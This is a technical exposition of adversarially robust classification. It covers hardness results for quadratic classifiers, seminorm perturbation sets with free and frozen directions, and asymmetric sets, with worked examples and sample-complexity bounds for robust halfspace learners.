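The key point in the construction has all x-coordinates equal to 0, an extra coordinate t = 2γ, and label −1. The intended classifier is p(x, t) = xᵀAx − t, where A contains the coefficients aᵢⱼ and γ = 1/s. At the key point, p equals −2γ. A shift of size γ can raise −t by γ and xᵀAx by γ² times the maximum of the quadratic program. If that maximum is below s, p rises by less than 2γ and the label cannot change. If the maximum is above qs, with q = 50, a shift of 0.2γ can change the label, because it can raise p by more than 0.2γ + 0.04 × 50γ = 2.2γ. The square root appears in the theorem because scaling a shift by some factor scales a quadratic term by the square of that factor. The remaining points force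 any other correct quadratic classifier to stay close to p.

Arora and colleagues showed in 2005 that q can be as large as (log n)^c for some constant c > 0. Their proof needs a stronger assumption than NP ≠ RP, namely that NP problems cannot all be solved in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly more than polynomial. The best known algorithm for quadratic programming achieves a factor of order log n. Reducing the radius loss below √(log n) would improve on that factor, so Awasthi and colleagues consider a better certification procedure unlikely.

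A second theorem covers learners that accept a higher robust risk instead of a smaller perturbation radius. It again assumes NP ≠ RP and shows that, for any fixed ε below ¼, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish distributions for which some quadratic classifier has robust risk zero from those for which every quadratic classifier has robust risk above ε.

#### Deciding and learning

Both theorems are about deciding whether a robust quadratic classifier exists. Awasthi and colleagues apply the first to learners that either return a robust classifier or declare failure. Montasser and colleagues summarise the work more strongly, as showing that even weak robust learning is intractable. But a learner in the clean-label setting only has to succeed when a robust classifier exists, and checking whether its output is robust is itself hard.

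This difference matters in the construction behind the first theorem. A learner could read every entry of A from the positions and labels of the training points, then return xᵀAx − t without solving the quadratic program. This classifier is robust in every instance of the first case. The theorem rules out efficient learners that recognise when they have failed, but not efficient learners that succeed whenever success is possible.

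The choice of norm also matters. For ℓ2 shifts, a quadratic polynomial g(δ) is non-negative on the ball of radius γ exactly when, for some λ ≥ 0, the polynomial

g(δ) − λ(γ² − ‖δ‖₂²)

is non-negative for every δ. This result, known as the S-lemma, turns robustness at each training point into a semidefinite constraint on the coefficients of p and one extra variable λ. A learner can then find a robust quadratic classifier for clean training data with a single semidefinite program and almost no loss of radius.

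## Seminorm balls: perturbations that are free in some directions

The last section assumed bounded perturbation sets, but some adversaries can change certain features without limit. For example, a loan applicant can type any number into a field that nobody checks. A seminorm can describe such cases because it has all the properties of a norm, except that it may be zero on nonzero vectors.

Let ‖δ‖ be a seminorm, and let U(x) be the set of all points x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ. The vectors with seminorm zero form a subspace V. Every multiple of a vector in V is also in V, so the adversary can move x any distance in these free directions, however small γ is. Cullina and colleagues instead start from a perturbation set B that is closed, convex and symmetric around the origin, and define the seminorm of δ as the smallest factor by which one must scale B to contain δ. V is then the largest subspace inside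 B.

Three examples show what free directions can look like:

- **A feature the adversary can set at will.** The other features have an ordinary limit, such as ℓ∞ shifts of up to γ. V is the axis of the free feature.
- **A uniform brightness shift.** The adversary adds the same number to every pixel of an image and then changes each pixel by up to γ. The seminorm of δ is half the difference between its largest and smallest entries, and V contains the multiples of (1, …, 1).
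- **Monitored totals.** The adversary may choose any δ with ‖Aδ‖₂ ≤ γ, where A is a matrix of rank below d. Each row of A is a quantity that someone monitors, and V contains the changes that leave all of these quantities the same. If the rows are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2), a fraudster can move money from the second account to the first, because only their sum is monitored.

As before, the correct label must stay the same throughout U(x), which now includes every shift of x along V. For example, brightness should not be a free direction when the task is to distinguish day from night.

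### What a robust halfspace has to ignore

The dual-norm identity still holds. The worst shift lowers y(w·x + b) by γ‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of seminorm at most 1. But this value can now be infinite. If w·v is nonzero for some v in V, the adversary can move any x along v until the score has the wrong sign, so the halfspace's robust risk is 100%. A robust halfspace must therefore have w orthogonal to V.

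For such a w, the component of x along V does not affect the score, so the learner can remove it from every training point. What remains is a problem in d − dim V dimensions. No non-zero vector there has seminorm zero, so the adversary's set is an ordinary norm ball. For the three examples, the condition on w and the dual norm are as follows:

| Adversary | Condition on w | Dual norm if the condition holds |
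|---|---|---|
| Sets feature j at will, ℓ∞ shifts elsewhere | wⱼ = 0 | ‖w‖₁ |
| Brightness shift plus ℓ∞ shifts | the weights sum to zero | ‖w‖₁ |
| ‖Aδ‖₂ ≤ γ | w = Aᵀu for some u | the smallest ‖u‖₂ with Aᵀu = w |

The last row follows from w·δ = u·(Aδ) ≤ ‖u‖₂·‖Aδ‖₂. The shortest u has the form Aδ, so some shift attains the bound. In the accounts example, w = (3, 3, 8) comes from u = (3, 4) and has dual norm 5. For w = (3, 2, 8), no such u exists, and moving an amount t from the second account to the first raises the score by t.

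Real brightness shifts have a limit, since pixels saturate. If the adversary can add at most C to every pixel, in either direction, the score drops by at most

γ‖w‖₁ + C·|Σwⱼ|.

This is an ordinary norm of w, and a large C pushes the sum of the weights towards zero. Treating a small C as unlimited can rule out good halfspaces, as the next example shows.

### An example with three pixels

Suppose the three-pixel images (6, 3, 1) and (7, 2, 4) have label +1, and (2, 2, 2) and (0, 3, 1) have label −1. The adversary can shift the brightness of a whole image by any amount and also change each pixel by up to γ.

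Without brightness shifts, the best halfspace for ℓ∞ shifts is w = (1, 0, 0) with b = −4, which has a margin of 2. It fails when brightness can change freely, because adding 3 to every pixel of (2, 2, 2) raises the first pixel to 5, and the halfspace then labels the point +1.

To find a robust halfspace, the learner takes the linear program for ℓ∞ shifts and adds one equation, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0. It then maximises s subject to

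- 6w₁ + 3w₂ + w₃ + b ≥ s, from (6, 3, 1)
- 7w₁ + 2w₂ + 4w₃ + b ≥ s, from (7, 2, 4)
- −b ≥ s, from (2, 2, 2), where the weights cancel
- −3w₂ − w₃ − b ≥ s, from (0, 3, 1)
- |w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| ≤ 1.

The average of the first two constraints is 6.5w₁ + 2.5w₂ + 2.5w₃ + b ≥ s. Since the weights sum to zero, the left side equals 4w₁ + b. Adding the third constraint gives 4w₁ ≥ 2s. A weight cannot exceed ½ if all weights sum to zero and their absolute values sum to at most 1, so s is at most 1.

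The halfspace w = (½, −¼, −¼), b = −1 reaches this limit, with margins of 1, 1, 1 and 2. Its score depends only on the difference between the first pixel and the average of the other two, so a brightness shift does not change the score. At γ = 0.9, the adversary can lower the score of (6, 3, 1) from 1 to 0.1 but cannot change its label.

No halfspace is robust at γ = 1. The adversary can subtract (1, −1, −1) from both positive images, which makes their average (5.5, 3.5, 3.5). It can also move (2, 2, 2) to that same point by adding (1, −1, −1) and brightening every pixel by 2.5.

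If the brightness shift is at most C = 0.5, the halfspace w = (1, 0, 0) withstands every γ below 1.5. A learner that treats brightness as free would miss this halfspace and achieve robustness only for γ < 1.

### Less data, but a higher best risk

Cullina and colleagues prove that halfspaces have adversarial VC dimension

d + 1 − dim V.

In the proof for norm balls, the vector of margins depended linearly on the d + 1 numbers in w and b. Now w must be orthogonal to V, which leaves d + 1 − dim V free numbers, so the margin vectors lie in a subspace of at most that dimension. The rest of the proof shows that for any set of more than d + 1 − dim V points, there is an error pattern that no classifier can produce.

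The halfspaces that are not orthogonal to V do not affect this argument, because they are wrong at every point and the impossible pattern has at least one correct point. The lower bound again uses points with equal labels, this time in the space orthogonal to V.

The weaker bound of d + 1 already implies that a polynomial number of examples is enough, but the difference between the bounds can matter in practice. For d = 100 and clean labels, the earlier calculation gave about 46,000 examples at ε = δ = 0.05. With 50 free directions, the same formula gives about 23,000.

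Free directions make the adversary stronger, but they also leave fewer useful halfspaces to choose from, so the learner needs fewer examples to get close to the best one. That halfspace may still be poor, since Cullina and colleagues also show that the lowest achievable risk can only rise or stay the same when the adversary is allowed more perturbations.

In the extreme case, every direction is free, and only the two constant classifiers are ever right. The adversarial VC dimension is then 1. The learner only has to find the more common label, but its risk is the share of the other label, which can be as high as 50%.

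This reduction depends on the structure of halfspaces. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) studies people who change their features to get a better decision. It constructs a class whose VC dimension is 1 when nobody can change their features but infinite when people can shift them within any positive radius.

### What carries over with clean labels

If the dual norm has a formula, the learner adds the equation w·v = 0 for each vector v in a basis of V. The three-pixel example needed one such equation. The guarantee at the full radius and the polynomial running time stay the same.

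The clean-label guarantee of Montasser and colleagues for general sets also covers seminorm balls, but their nested ellipsoid search does not work directly on a set with free directions. The inner search requires a bounded U(x) to start from, and free directions make U(x) unbounded. They also confine the robust weight vectors to a lower-dimensional subspace, while the outer search requires a set of weight vectors with positive volume. Removing V first solves both problems.

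A learner that does not know V can find it with d queries to the separation oracle, if the adversary has at least some freedom in every direction. Each query tests a point x + Rv, where R is very large and v is a unit vector orthogonal to everything found so far. If the oracle accepts the point, v is a free direction. Otherwise the oracle returns a vector c for which c·z has an upper limit over U(x). This is possible only if c is orthogonal to V. It must also have a positive inner product with v, so it is a new direction outside V. (R has to be large enough that a bounded direction is never accepted.)

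### What carries over with random or bounded label errors

Montasser and colleagues prove their theorem on random label errors only for ℓp balls. The following extension is derived from their lemmas but is not in their paper.

The analysis of the two-slope loss involves only the scores w·x and u·x, where u is the true halfspace, so it does not depend on the norm. The optimisation does depend on it. After removing V, the learner needs three things:

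1. **Inputs bounded in the seminorm.** If ‖x‖ ≤ 1, then no w with ‖w‖\* ≤ 1 gives a score above 1 in absolute value. The component of x along V can be arbitrarily large.
2. **An efficient projection onto the dual ball.** For the free feature, the learner sets wⱼ to zero and projects the other weights as usual. For brightness, it subtracts one number from all weights and then moves each weight towards zero by a second number, stopping at zero. Two nested binary searches find the right numbers.
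3. **A polynomial comparison with Euclidean length.** Suppose c₁‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖ ≤ c₂‖δ‖₂ for every δ orthogonal to V. Then inputs have Euclidean length at most 1/c₁ and allowed weight vectors at most c₂.

With λ = η, the required number of examples at radius γ/2 is then

(c₂/c₁)² · 4(1 − η)²/(ε²γ²(1 − 2η)²).

The second factor is the number for ℓ2 shifts. By John's theorem, every norm in k dimensions has c₂/c₁ ≤ √k after a suitable linear change of coordinates, so the first factor need not exceed d − dim V. The best coordinates can be difficult to find, but any coordinates that make c₂/c₁ polynomial are enough for a polynomial-time algorithm. A separation oracle suffices to find such coordinates and to compute the projection.

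The update for bounded label errors has the same three requirements, because its key inequality also involves only scores. The noise assumption still holds after we remove V, because even if two images that differ only in brightness have different flip rates, the average of these rates is at most η.

#### A shortcut through a matrix

Many seminorms have the form ‖Aδ‖_p for some matrix A. For these, the learner can compute z = Ax for each input x and run the existing ℓp algorithm on z. If the algorithm returns a vector u that is robust to ℓp shifts of z, then w = Aᵀu is equally robust on the original inputs, because shifting x by δ shifts z by Aδ.

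Any robust halfspace on the original inputs gives one on z with the same margin. This holds because, by the Hahn–Banach theorem, every w with finite dual norm equals Aᵀu for some u whose ℓq norm is the dual norm of w.

The earlier results on ℓ2 shifts, both with clean labels and with label errors, thus apply directly to ‖Aδ‖₂ as long as ‖Ax‖₂ is at most 1. The brightness seminorm also has the required form, because it is the largest value of |δᵢ − δⱼ|/2 over all pairs of pixels. An image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs. The mirror descent method for ℓ∞ then multiplies the number of examples by about 27, up from 15 without free brightness. Euclidean gradient descent on the original pixels would multiply it by 392, but each mirror descent step takes more computation because it updates a weight for every pair.

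### What carries over with arbitrary label errors

The guessing algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues depends on the norm only through the mistake bound M of its online learner. The running time is exponential in M, so handling a new seminorm efficiently requires an online learner with a small M.

A Perceptron that updates on worst-case shifted points has

M ≤ (c₂/c₁)² · ((1 + γ′)/(γ − γ′))²,

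where γ′ is the slightly smaller radius at which the algorithm trains. The ratio c₂/c₁ is now in the exponent of the running time, so a factor of d makes the guaranteed running time exponential in the dimension.

The matrix shortcut avoids this for some seminorms. For ‖Aδ‖_p with finite p ≥ 2, M has order p/(ν²γ²), as for ordinary ℓp shifts at relaxed radius (1 − ν)γ. For ‖Aδ‖∞, it has order log k/(ν²γ²), where k is the number of rows of A. When brightness can change freely, k is the number of pixel pairs, so log d is replaced by log k, which is less than 2 log d. The running time is therefore still d^O(1/γ²) for fixed ν and error factor.

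Every symmetric polyhedron with 2k faces is the unit ball of a seminorm ‖Aδ‖∞, where A has k rows. The ℓ1 ball has 2^d faces, so log k grows linearly with d. This fits the earlier finding that every online learner for ℓ1 margins can make at least d mistakes.

The hardness results also hold for seminorm balls. Any norm-ball problem becomes a seminorm-ball problem if we add a feature that the adversary can set to any value. The best risk stays the same because a robust halfspace must give the new feature zero weight.

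Gaussian or log-concave inputs with variance 1 in every direction keep these properties when V is removed. The ℓ2 results therefore still apply if the adversary's set in the remaining directions is a Euclidean ball. For the seminorm ‖Aδ‖₂, that set is usually not a Euclidean ball, and changing coordinates to make it one changes the variances of the inputs.

### Directions the adversary cannot touch

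The opposite case is a frozen direction, along which the adversary cannot move a point. An example is the time stamp that a server adds to each login request. The adversary's ball is then flat, and the dual norm of w is zero if w uses only frozen features. If such a halfspace classifies the original point correctly, it also classifies every perturbed version correctly, at any radius.

The adversarial VC dimension is still d + 1 if there are no free directions. Halfspaces with dual norm zero cannot be scaled to dual norm 1, but the proof can treat them like constant classifiers and set the radius to zero. The second proof by Cullina and colleagues does not use the dual norm. It divides the points into two groups whose weighted averages coincide up to a free shift, then shifts all the points so that the averages still coincide. The halfspace would have to label one group +1 and the other −1,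 so both labels would apply to the common average, which is a contradiction.

The learner has no difficulty with clean labels, because the constraints yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 + γ‖w‖\* still define a convex problem. The term γ‖w‖\* is zero for weight vectors that use only frozen features. If those features alone separate the classes, the data are robustly separable at every radius, so the program that maximizes the margin has no finite maximum.

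With label errors, the learner searches over all w with ‖w‖\* ≤ 1. This set is now unbounded, so the learner also needs a limit R on the Euclidean length of the frozen weights. For instance, suppose that only one frozen feature separates the classes, with values 0.001 and −0.001. A score above γ = 0.1 then requires a weight above 100, so R must be larger than 100.

The limit R affects how much data is needed. Suppose the adversary makes ℓ2 shifts to the other features, and the frozen and unfrozen parts of each input both have Euclidean length at most 1. With random errors, the number of examples needed then grows by a factor of 2(1 + R²), which is 202 for R = 10 and about 20,000 for R = 100. A large R is much worse with arbitrary errors, because the Perceptron's mistake bound grows by the same factor.

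### Asymmetric sets

If B is bounded but not symmetric, the asymmetry only shifts the offset, as the last section showed. The learner can therefore train against a symmetric set and correct the offset afterwards. This set is (B − B)/2, which contains half of every difference between two shifts in B.

Suppose the adversary can brighten each pixel by up to 2γ but never darken it. The symmetric set is then the ℓ∞ ball of radius γ. After training, the learner subtracts γΣwⱼ from b. This works under all the assumptions about labels, but not for halfspaces that must have b = 0.

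If the adversary can raise feature j without limit but never lower it, the learner loses nothing by setting wⱼ to zero, just as if the adversary could also lower it. An email sender, for example, can add any number of harmless words but may have to keep the words that carry the message. If wⱼ is positive, the adversary can make the halfspace label every negative example +1, and always answering +1 makes no more errors than that. If wⱼ is negative, the adversary can make the halfspace label every positive example −1, and always answering −1 does at least as well.

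The formula d + 1 − dim V no longer holds for such sets. In the plane, suppose the adversary can raise both coordinates without limit but cannot lower either. V contains only the zero vector, so the formula gives 3, but the adversarial VC dimension is 2. A halfspace can classify positive examples correctly under every allowed shift only if neither of its weights is negative. Such halfspaces shatter the points (0, 1) and (1, 0), but no set of three points.

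The learner can do better if only one class has an adversary. Spammers alter their emails, but ordinary senders have no reason to. If spam has label +1 and spammers can only add words, they can exploit only negative weights. With clean labels, the learner therefore replaces wⱼ = 0 with wⱼ ≥ 0. The penalty on w is then no longer a norm, because it can differ between w and −w. If some labels are wrong, the positive weights on these words need a separate limit, like the weights on frozen features.
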